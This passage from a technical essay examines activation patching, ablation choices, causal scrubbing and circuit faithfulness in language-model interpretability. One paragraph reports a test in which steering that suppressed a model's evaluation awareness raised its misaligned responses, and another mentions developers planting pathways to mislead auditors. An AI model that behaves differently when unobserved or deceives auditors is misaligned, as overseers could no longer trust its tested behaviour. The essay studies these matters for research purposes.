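Without the dormant pathway they would be 1 and 0. The conditional values are 1/2 and 1/2 either way.

Most patching experiments replace one component at a time and do not average over orders. Under the interventional baseline, resampling $h_2$ alone moves $y$ from 1 to an average of 3, and resampling $h_1$ alone moves it to an average of 0. Under the conditional baseline, the only value consistent with the other head is the one already there, so neither replacement has any effect, even though the later layers read $h_1$ on every prompt.

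A large interventional effect does not show that a head takes part in the behaviour. The −1 for $h_2$ reflects the weights, but it corresponds to nothing that happens on a natural prompt. The conditional baseline avoids this error, but it cannot show which head the later layers read, because it would assign the same credits if $y=h_2$. To separate the two heads, a researcher has to make them disagree, which never happens on a natural prompt in this network.

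### Components in different layers cause one another

For a program's inputs, the do-operator leads to the interventional baseline because setting one input leaves the others unchanged. Two heads in the same layer behave much like two such inputs, since both read the residual stream that the earlier layers produced and neither reads the other's output. Heskes and colleagues compare several causal structures that produce the same correlation between two features. Heads in the same layer match the structure in which a hidden common cause drives both features. In that structure, setting one feature also leaves the distribution of the other unchanged.

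Heads in different layers can form a causal chain. Suppose $h_2$ is in a later layer and copies $h_1$. If a researcher sets $h_1$, $h_2$ changes with it and so has its conditional distribution given $h_1$. If the researcher sets $h_2$ instead, $h_1$ doesn't change and keeps its interventional distribution. Setting a head therefore produces a conditional baseline downstream and an interventional one upstream.

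Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values let effects pass along the chain in this way, which removes some unnatural states but not all of them. For a prompt with $s=+1$, they assign the heads 1 and 0, as if the dormant pathway did not exist, because $h_2$ follows $h_1$ whenever the researcher keeps $h_1$. For $s=-1$, they assign −2 and 1, whereas the values would be −1 and 0 in a network without the pathway. They differ because the researcher keeps $h_2$ at −1 while $h_1$ varies, which switches the pathway on.

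The researcher must also decide how to treat components downstream of a patch. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) distinguish letting the later component recompute, which measures the total effect, from clamping it at its original value, which measures a direct effect. For a prompt with $s=-1$, overwriting head $h_1$ with +1 gives an output of 1 if $h_2$ recomputes and 5 if the researcher clamps it.

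Recomputation also makes the phrase "consistent with the kept values" ambiguous. In feature attribution, kept features do not change when others are replaced, but in a network, a kept head downstream of a removed one usually changes when the replacement is patched in. The definition of a conditional baseline therefore has to specify whether the replacement must be consistent with the downstream values from before the patch or with the values recomputed after it.

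Kadu and colleagues ask whether an effect measured for one head still holds after an earlier head changes. Patching one head at a time may not answer this. In their idealised case, each head's output is a single number and later heads depend linearly on earlier ones. If the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three or less, single-head patches can determine 7 of the 10 independent terms for two heads, and 16 of the 56 for five heads.

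Their remedy is to patch both heads together and calculate

$$T = Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

$Y(u,v)$ is the output when the researcher sets the earlier head to $u$ and the later one to $v$, where 0 stands for a head's original output. $T$ is zero if the two effects add up. For the invented network at $s=-1$, with +1 as the replacement for both heads, $T=1-5-(-1)+(-1)=-4$, which reveals the dormant pathway.

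Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, pairing heads that steer attention away from the repeated name with the later heads that copy the other name. In the median run, $T$ was 2.62% of the later head's typical effect, although the largest value in a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its limits on size but left a comparison with unrelated heads unresolved. These pairs of heads seem to have no large hidden interaction in the states tested. Because the experiment forces the later head's output, it does not test the earlier heads' main role in the circuit, which is to change what the later heads copy.

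Even without hidden interactions, effects do not always pass along a causal chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them and survives because they ducked, but who would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early head in a network may strongly affect a later head that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output.

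A circuit that includes only components with a large effect on the output can omit the steps that explain how the circuit works. Mueller examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that showed how the model computed that feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of the output, the search found detectors for single numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

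### The prompt determines every activation

In most data, a conditional baseline can draw different replacement values because the known features don't fully determine the others. For example, two 20-year-olds with identical records may have made different numbers of claims. Geiger and colleagues, however, treat a network as a deterministic causal model, which has exactly one solution for each input when it contains no loops. Once the prompt is known, each component has only one possible value, so a conditional baseline can only replace that value with itself.

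Leaving the prompt out of the condition hardly helps, because activations usually identify the prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and co-authors that two different prompts produce different residual streams with probability one when the model's initial weights are random. The result still holds after ordinary training. In exact arithmetic, the residual stream at the last position is therefore enough to recover the whole prompt, and so every other activation.

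Conditioning on complete activations would make Shapley values uninformative. If each head's output identified the prompt, keeping any single head would determine the model's output, so the first head in any ordering would get all the credit. Averaged over orderings, each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would get 1/144 of the credit, whatever the model computed. Unique patient records caused the same problem in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data.

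A usable conditional baseline must therefore condition on something coarser. The natural choice is a variable $Z$ that the researcher's hypothesis says the component carries. The replacement $\tilde a$ then comes from other prompts with the same value of that variable:

$$\tilde a \sim P(a \mid Z = z)$$

Suppose the hypothesis is that a head in the name-completion circuit carries only which name occurs twice. For a sentence that repeats "John", the researcher replaces the head's activation with one from a different sentence that also repeats "John". If the output changes, the head carries other information that affects the output. *Causal scrubbing* tests whole circuits this way. If $Z$, the information the head is hypothesized to carry, is the same for every prompt, the method reduces to the interventional baseline. If $Z$ is the prompt itself, the replacement changes nothing.

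An unchanged output is weak evidence, because the output would also stay the same if the later layers ignored the head. The researcher can add an *interchange intervention*, Geiger and colleagues' term for setting a component to the value it would have under another input. Here the activation would come from a sentence that repeats "Mary", and the hypothesis predicts a specific change in the output. Passing both tests supports the hypothesis better than passing only one.

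However, matching on $Z$ does not keep the patched state natural. The two sentences may differ in topic, length or grammar, and other components will still carry the original values. If later layers respond to this mismatch, a dormant pathway can affect the result even though the researcher matched everything the hypothesis mentions. The coarser baseline therefore lacks the protection from unrealistic inputs that conditional credits have in feature attribution. Two researchers with different hypotheses will also use different baselines for the same head.

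### The earlier layers produce the data

When Chen and colleagues call conditional credits "true to the data", the data are facts about the world, such as that older drivers tend to have more experience whichever insurer they choose. Two attention heads, however, agree only because of the earlier layers, and another model trained on the same text might have no such pair. A conditional baseline for components is therefore true to the text and the earlier layers together.

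This removes one objection to the conditional baseline. In Frye and colleagues' optimal-model limit, the conditional value function for input features, $p(y\mid x_S)$, does not depend on the model. For a set of components with activations $a_S$, it becomes

$$v(S)=p(y\mid a_S)$$

Activations depend on the model's weights, so two equally accurate models can have different activations for the same input. A researcher can also collect as many activations as needed by running the model on more text, whereas an insurer has a limited number of customers.

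$v(S)$ measures how much a component's activation reveals about the output, and recordings of ordinary runs are enough to estimate it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such evidence on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. If a simple classifier can read sentiment from layer 12, the information is available there, but the model may not use it. The paper cites an experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which researchers erased the information that such classifiers use to identify parts of speech. BERT still predicted words almost as well as before.

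If a replacement activation fits all the other activations perfectly, patching it in adds nothing, because some prompt produces the patched state and the later layers respond as they would to that prompt. Only a mismatch between components can show which of them the later layers use. This is a stronger argument for the interventional baseline than the dummy property, since it does not depend on a view about how credit should be assigned.

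Supporters of the conditional baseline can reply that the agreement between the heads is part of the mechanism. Breaking it means studying the later layers as a separate function, on inputs the rest of the network may never supply. For input features, this objection was about the population of customers, which can change while the model stays the same. Inside a network with fixed weights, the earlier layers may make a combination of activations impossible for any prompt.

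### States that no prompt can produce

A clerk can enter a 20-year-old with 32 years of driving experience into the insurer's program and get a quote, even though no such customer could exist. By contrast, a user of a language model controls only the prompt and cannot set the output of a head directly. For internal components, the premise that impossible combinations are evidence about the program therefore requires a distinction between *reachable* activations, which some possible prompt would produce even if nobody has tested it, and unreachable ones.

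Suppose a rare prompt that the researcher did not test makes the invented network's heads disagree, with $h_1=+1$ and $h_2=-1$. The network will then output 5, which an interventional experiment would have revealed in advance but a conditional one would not. If no such prompt exists, the network can output 5 only when someone edits its activations. The credits on the tested prompts are the same in either case (2 and −1 for interventional, 1/2 and 1/2 for conditional), so the researcher needs separate evidence to determine whether any prompt can produce this state.

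Almost no edited state is reachable in the literal sense that some prompt produces exactly that state. Mishra and colleagues study *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a random vector almost surely gives a point outside this set. The same holds for the usual steering vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. A vector built to reproduce another prompt's activation at one position can succeed there, but the match almost surely fails at the next position.

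Patched states probably face the same problem. One head's activation may come from prompt A and the rest from prompt B. If each part could only have come from its own prompt, no single prompt can produce the combination. An average can also be a state that no input produces. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which is not on the circle.

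Exact reachability is therefore too strict to separate good experiments from bad ones. A patched state that differs from a natural one in the tenth decimal place is unreachable, but the later layers will usually produce much the same output from both. A more useful criterion is whether some prompt produces a state close enough to the patched one that the later layers give much the same output. The theorems do not cover this criterion. In experiments on three language models, Mishra and colleagues tried both recovering a prompt from the steered activations and using prompts filled with examples of the steered behaviour. Both methods produced activations far from the steered ones. This suggests a substantial gap, though two search methods cannot rule out that some other prompt would come close.

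Mishra and colleagues rightly warn that successful steering is not evidence that a prompt could cause the same behaviour, but they go too far in concluding that no real prompt does. Very different internal states can lead to the same text, so a prompt might produce the same harmful answer through a different internal state. They mention an Anthropic test in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses until researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. In one trial, 8% of its responses were then misaligned. Whether this predicts behaviour in real use depends on whether a convincing real-world prompt affects the later layers in a similar way, and the steering experiment cannot show that.

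### A search can mislead without a dishonest developer

The attacks on SHAP required a company that wanted to deceive an auditor. A similar error can arise inside a network without that intent if a researcher uses an optimiser to find the component to patch.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a variable in the researcher's hypothesis. As Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the direction until swapping the value along it between inputs produces the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. The standard training objective rewards only those outputs and does not penalize unnatural states.

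Suppose a researcher runs a much simpler search, looking for the head with the largest effect in the invented network by replacing each head's +1 with −1. Changing $h_1$ moves the output from 1 to −1, a difference of 2, while changing $h_2$ moves it from 1 to 5, a difference of 4. The search therefore selects $h_2$, even though $h_2$ contributes nothing on any natural prompt. Testing on new prompts would not expose the mistake, because the same replacement switches on the dormant pathway every time $s=+1$.

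The error requires only that a dormant pathway exists and that the search can find it. Training does little to directly constrain how the later layers respond to states that never arise, just as Hooker and Mentch's random forests made arbitrary predictions where they had no data. A search over directions also has far more candidates than a search over two heads. The argument that unnatural replacements are open to manipulation therefore applies to ordinary research as well, although a dishonest developer could make the error worse by building a pathway on purpose and steering researchers towards it.

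An optimiser rewarded for conditional effects would err differently, by accepting any component whose activation predicts the output, even a copy that later layers never use. In the invented network, its objective would not favour $h_1$ over $h_2$.

### What a patching result supports

Joshi and colleagues put activation patching on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. It supports the claim that intervening on a component changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the component is the only mechanism, that the behaviour requires it, or that the result holds for other prompts. They add that an effect may reflect the patch's source, strength and method of insertion.

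The claim therefore needs to state the baseline. When $s=+1$, drawing $h_2$ from all prompts raises the output from 1 to an average of 3. This is a result about mismatched heads, so it doesn't show that $h_2$ suppresses the output in ordinary runs.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could suggest more than the method had established. Papers often described patching results with phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The study assigned claims to rungs by their verbs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

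They also argue that patching cannot support claims on the top rung, such as that this particular answer would have been different without this head, because such claims require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for a raw activation. The network is deterministic and the researcher can run the same prompt again, so there are no hidden circumstances to reconstruct. Mueller likewise points out that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. Researchers do still need to say what stays fixed. At $s=-1$, for example, the answer for $h_1$ is 1 or 5 depending on whether $h_2$ is recomputed. For claims about concepts such as honesty, they must also show that a direction in the activations corresponds to the concept.

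A component can matter even when replacing it has no effect. In an example that Mueller takes from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken it, so testing one cause at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

The same thing happens if the invented network's later layers compute the larger of the two heads' outputs, $y=\max(h_1,h_2)$. At $s=+1$, replacing either head with −1 leaves the output at 1, while replacing both lowers it to −1. Shapley values handle this case better than single patches because they include orders in which the other head is already missing. Both baselines give each head a credit of 1/2, which is reasonable for a network that uses both. But the conditional baseline also gives each head 1/2 when the network uses only $h_1$, so an equal conditional split is not evidence of redundancy.

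Mueller recommends patching sets of components, and activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active. Activation is enough here, because setting either head to +1 at $s=-1$ raises the output to 1. Testing every set is impossible in a large model, so researchers must search selectively. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were simultaneously fully redundant, since their contributions usually add up and single patches can detect each one. Backup heads like those in the name-completion circuit were already well documented, and researchers can find them by removing the main heads before patching.

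## How much circuit results change with the choice of ablation

To test a circuit, researchers usually replace every component outside it, which can be most of the model. They have at least eight common ways to choose the replacement values. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### What each ablation keeps and breaks

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), sort ablations by whether the replacement depends on the current prompt. In a *total ablation*, which is the interventional baseline for a component, the replacement does not depend on the prompt and so carries no information about it. Every conditional baseline is a *partial ablation*, in which the replacement depends on the prompt and may preserve some of what the component carried.

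| Ablation | Replacement | What it keeps | What it breaks | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Nothing | Everything, including what never varies | Interventional, fixed value |
| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | What is constant across the dataset | All variation between prompts | Interventional, fixed value |
| Optimal constant | The fixed value that changes the model's output least | Whatever a fixed value can supply | All variation between prompts | Interventional, fixed value |
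| Resampling | Its activation on a random prompt | The component's natural range of values | The link to the current prompt | Interventional |
| Gaussian noise | Its activation after the researcher adds noise to the key words | The other words, and traces of the key words | Most of what the key words convey | Partial, but often unnatural |
| Template mean | Its average over prompts with the same template | Grammar and word order | Which names or facts fill the template | Between the two |
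| Matched prompt | Its activation on a prompt that differs in a few words | Everything the two prompts share | Only what differs | Close to conditional |
| Causal scrubbing | Its activation on a prompt that agrees on the hypothesised variable | That variable | Everything else about the prompt | Conditional inside the hypothesis, interventional outside it |

The ablations also differ in whether the component ever produces the replacement value. Suppose an attention head outputs 4 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the later layers add $(a-5)^2$ to a word's score, where $a$ is the head's output. They add 1 in both cases, so it makes no difference which value the head produces. They also add 1 if the output is resampled or set to the optimal constant, which is either 4 or 6. But they add 25 if the output is set to zero, and 0 if it is set to its mean of 5. A researcher who used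 zero ablation would report a large effect for a head whose information the model does not need.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defends resampling because it tests what researchers usually mean when they say a component does not matter. They mean that the behaviour may depend on the component's usual range of values but not on which prompt produced them. Resampling preserves the range and breaks the link to the prompt. To test the stronger claim that later layers never read the component at all, a researcher could insert enormous numbers, which would break most models.

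Resampling has a cost of its own, because it supplies wrong information as well as removing the right information. Li and Janson call the first effect *spoofing* and the second *deletion*. The difference is easy to calculate if the model's output is simply the component's value $a$ and the researcher measures squared error. With $a'$ as the value from an independent random prompt,

$$E\big[(a - E[a])^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a), \qquad E\big[(a-a')^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

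Resampling $a$ produces twice the average squared error of replacing it with its mean, although both remove all information about the prompt. If $a$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean is always off by 1, while a resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half. The average squared error is therefore 1 for the mean and 2 for resampling.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

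Causal scrubbing is the closest relative of a conditional baseline among these methods. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of steps and matches each step to a component of the model. In an example adapted from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C do not matter. One round of the test goes as follows:

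1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). D's answer should be yes.
2. Draw another input for which D's answer should also be yes, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A's answer should be yes and B's no.
3. Draw a separate input for each of these answers. For A, (4, 1, 9) will do because its first number is above 3. For B, (7, 2, 5) will do because its second number is not.
4. Run A with the 4 it is supposed to need, and take the other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B with the 2.
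5. Take C's activation from another random input.
6. Compute D from these activations, finish the run and compare the output with the correct answer for the reference input.

The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average loss, a measure of the model's error, with that of the intact model. The usual score is

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{shuffled} - L_{scrubbed}}{L_{shuffled} - L_{model}}$$

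where $L_{shuffled}$ is the loss when someone reassigns the correct answers at random. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

The method simultaneously makes every replacement that the hypothesis permits. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, which makes the test harder. Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output, and it specified what each head depends on. Tests of two parts of the hypothesis recovered 84% and 88% of the performance, and a test of the whole recovered 72%. The full test combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood Research attributes the shortfall to subtle errors in the hypothesis. Such an unnatural mixture might also disturb the later layers by itself, and the two causes cannot be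 separated from the score alone.

The second test concerned *induction*, in which a model that has seen B follow A predicts B when A comes up again. The widely accepted explanation of the mechanism recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers filled gaps in that explanation by letting the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding further pathways.

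Causal scrubbing shares a weakness with conditional credits for input features. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method allows the same replacements for both, so a researcher who mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other gets the same score as one who identifies it correctly. For the same reason, a conditional baseline cannot separate age from experience in the insurer's formula. An incomplete explanation can also score too well if it leaves out components that normally suppress the behaviour.

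It is unclear how high a score should be. A few months after publication, one of the developers commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have seemed reassuring, but a middling score could mean that an explanation was mostly right or practically useless. The developer proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

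### Which components seem to matter

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making the corrupted prompt for activation patching. One adds Gaussian noise to the key words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words when they enter the model. The noise has three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation. The other swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

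The factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Corrupting the prompts with noise gave a clear peak in the effect of restoration around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of where the model retrieves facts. Swapping words instead gave a peak that hardly stood out. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

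On the name-completion task, the two methods also picked out different heads. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects on the probability of the right name, swapping words detected one of the three main heads that copy the name and three of the four that steer attention away from the repeated name. Adding noise detected none of the three copying heads and two of the other four. Neither method came close to recovering the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with more laborious methods.

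Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that changes the model's output least on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; E\big[L\big(M(X;\,a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M(X;a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ is the difference between the two. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, finds $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage. No total ablation can do less damage than $a^*$, because each one is equivalent to setting the component to a constant drawn from some distribution, and the average damage over those constants is at least as large as the damage from $a^*$.

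Li and Janson measured how removing each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small affects the name-completion task. For the median component, the table gives the effect under the optimal constant as a share of the effect under each of the other ablations. The last column shows how closely each ablation's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

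| Ablation | Optimal-constant effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resampling | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 32% | 0.83 |
| Mean over task prompts | 33% | 0.83 |
| Matched prompt | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, zero ablation has nine times the effect of the optimal constant. Component rankings differ less than effect sizes do, except under zero ablation. Li and Janson define importance as the loss that remains under the best possible replacement, so they attribute the extra damage from the other total ablations to spoofing. But a constant can still do part of the task. Every prompt here calls for a name, so a constant could raise the scores of all names and hide that the component normally does this.

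They also applied the method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. With noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made the effect look less localized in attention layers, whereas in Zhang and Nanda's experiment it made the effect look more localized in MLPs, so there is no simple correction factor for converting old results obtained with noise into new ones.

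### How good a circuit looks

Wang and colleagues reported that a name-completion circuit of 26 heads recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. In the version of their retest closest to the original explanation, Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions that the explanation specifies, and the median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% is also a failure to match the model, because it means the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name is larger than the full model's.

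The score fell when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole heads. It also fell when they replaced activations at every token position. It rose when they averaged over more sentences, and it was higher for sentences that name the giver first than for those that name the recipient first.

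The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after taking the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real task, this second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can score well on average and still fail on many prompts.

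Resampling and mean ablation can give different results even when no circuit is left to test. Miller and colleagues replaced all the activations in Pythia 2.8B, another open language model, on a task that asks for an athlete's sport from three options. With mean activations, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations carried information about the wrong sport. A circuit's score under resampling therefore depends partly on its ability to overcome misleading information.

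Li and Janson found differences of similar size when they searched for the best circuits automatically. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal constants differed from the full model by 32% less than the best one under matched prompts, 62% less than the best under the mean and 88% less than the best under resampling. Under optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size as Wang and colleagues' improved on theirs by only 29%, while under the other ablations, even circuits smaller than theirs improved on it by 84% to 85%.

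Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since researchers who understood the mechanism in detail should have found most of its important parts. This reasoning holds only if the handmade circuit is nearly right, which is one of the things the ablations were supposed to test.

### Newer circuits and larger models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) sought smaller circuits by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task to a set standard. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally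 well.

Gao and colleagues froze every component outside a circuit at its mean over the general training data. This mean preserves less about the task than Wang and colleagues' template average, so the circuit has to supply more of the task information itself. Gao and colleagues accept Redwood Research's objection that a mean can be an unnatural value. They argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen components, and that unnatural values should harm performance far more often than help it, so a good score is unlikely to be a fluke. To guard against the loss of variation that the model needs, they also removed only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

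Their argument is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker for one that an optimiser found by trying many combinations, because the search can select the rare cases in which a frozen value helps. Their procedure also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final outputs to improve the fit, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores when they ablated with activations from matched prompts, but the circuits were less satisfying. The more of the context a baseline matches, the more of the mechanism it can supply from outside the circuit. For example, one task is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching preserves the name wherever the model represents it. A circuit can then score well without the part that carries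 the name to the end of the text, although the model needs that part to find the right variable.

They also acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, which they think will be necessary in some form for full confidence. Causal scrubbing requires that any two activations with the same hypothesised meaning be interchangeable, which was true of the circuits only on some tasks. It also requires that irrelevant components be free to take any of their natural values. In early tests, this second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Some of the difficulty may come from the extra damage that wrong information does, and some from components missing from the circuits.

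The best evidence for one of these circuits involves no ablation. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The comment on causal scrubbing had called for this kind of practical check, though this one covers only one task.

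Other conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent in which parts they used across examples, but removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of individual neurons mattered more for their own task than for others, but the neurons in them varied from example to example.

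The main experiments set the removed parts to zero, and repeat runs replaced them with their mean over corrupted versions of the task's prompts. In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of similar parts, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits, in percentage points. EAP-IG and RelP use gradients to estimate which parts patching would pick out.

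| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions held under both ablations. For circuits of heads and MLPs, accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. The circuit-finding method mattered much more, since necessity was about five times higher with EAP-IG than with RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared, on average, only 23% of their combined heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

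Li and Subramani's results were probably so stable partly because they compared each removal with other removals of the same kind, which cancels much of the general damage. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, whereas Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and removed the rest. But zero and the mean are both fixed values that do not depend on the current prompt, and the rerun tested the same circuits instead of searching for new ones. The agreement does not show that the results would hold under resampling or matched prompts.

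### Different questions and wrong answers

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, as Miller and colleagues show with tiny transformers whose weights a compiler generated from known programs. One program reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in its network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

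Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this network, and all three seemed to fall short. But the researchers had graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, even though the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues graded versions of the same methods against the circuit that resampling requires, all three could recover it perfectly. Both circuits are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task. Similarly, a researcher should use zero ablation if they want the name-completion circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted.

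This defence does not cover every result. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with noise, one early head in GPT-2 small seemed to reduce the model's performance on name completion. On ordinary prompts, the same head helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice. It reads the noisy embeddings directly, and adding the noise largely removed its usual attention pattern. Someone relying on the noise experiments would wrongly conclude that the head hurts performance on the task. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that noise inflates results in general, but they recommend swapping words instead.

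The right ablation also depends on the question. An engineer who plans to delete a head to save computing time needs to know the effect of zero ablation. For a researcher who wants to know what information the head contributes, most of that effect may be irrelevant. Matched prompts work well for finding where a model distinguishes a set from a string, but poorly for showing that a circuit contains everything the model needs for the task.

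Most of the variation in circuit scores therefore seems to arise because different ablations test different things, and papers that report a score without saying what it measures make the problem worse. The remaining errors are hard to detect from the scores alone. Suppose a circuit works when the researcher freezes the other components at their mean activations but fails when the researcher resamples them. The circuit may be incomplete because later layers use information from those components and can tolerate missing information but not wrong information. Or the later layers may be reacting to a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about how networks respond to unnatural internal states.

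## Whether unnatural activations give wrong answers about mechanism

Researchers who patch a model usually treat a change in its output as evidence of how the model works on ordinary prompts. This inference fails if the patch activates a pathway that is dormant on those prompts. Most researchers accept that this can happen, but they disagree about how often it does and whether it makes a successful patch misleading.

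### A direction the model does not use

Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches a direction within a component instead of the whole component. If $a$ is the component's activation, $a'$ its activation in the source run and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{patched} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that such a patch needs two things to work. The value along $v$ must differ between the two prompts, and the later layers must respond to changes along $v$. A direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources:

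$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{disconnected} + v_{dormant})$$

The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but that direction doesn't affect any later layer. A change along the dormant direction would affect later layers, but its value is the same on both prompts. Patching along $v$ changes the value along the dormant direction by half the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction.

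Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden layer has three values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
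| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole hidden layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In ordinary runs, only the third value carries the signal, and the second is always 0. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gets the same output by raising the second value, without changing the third.

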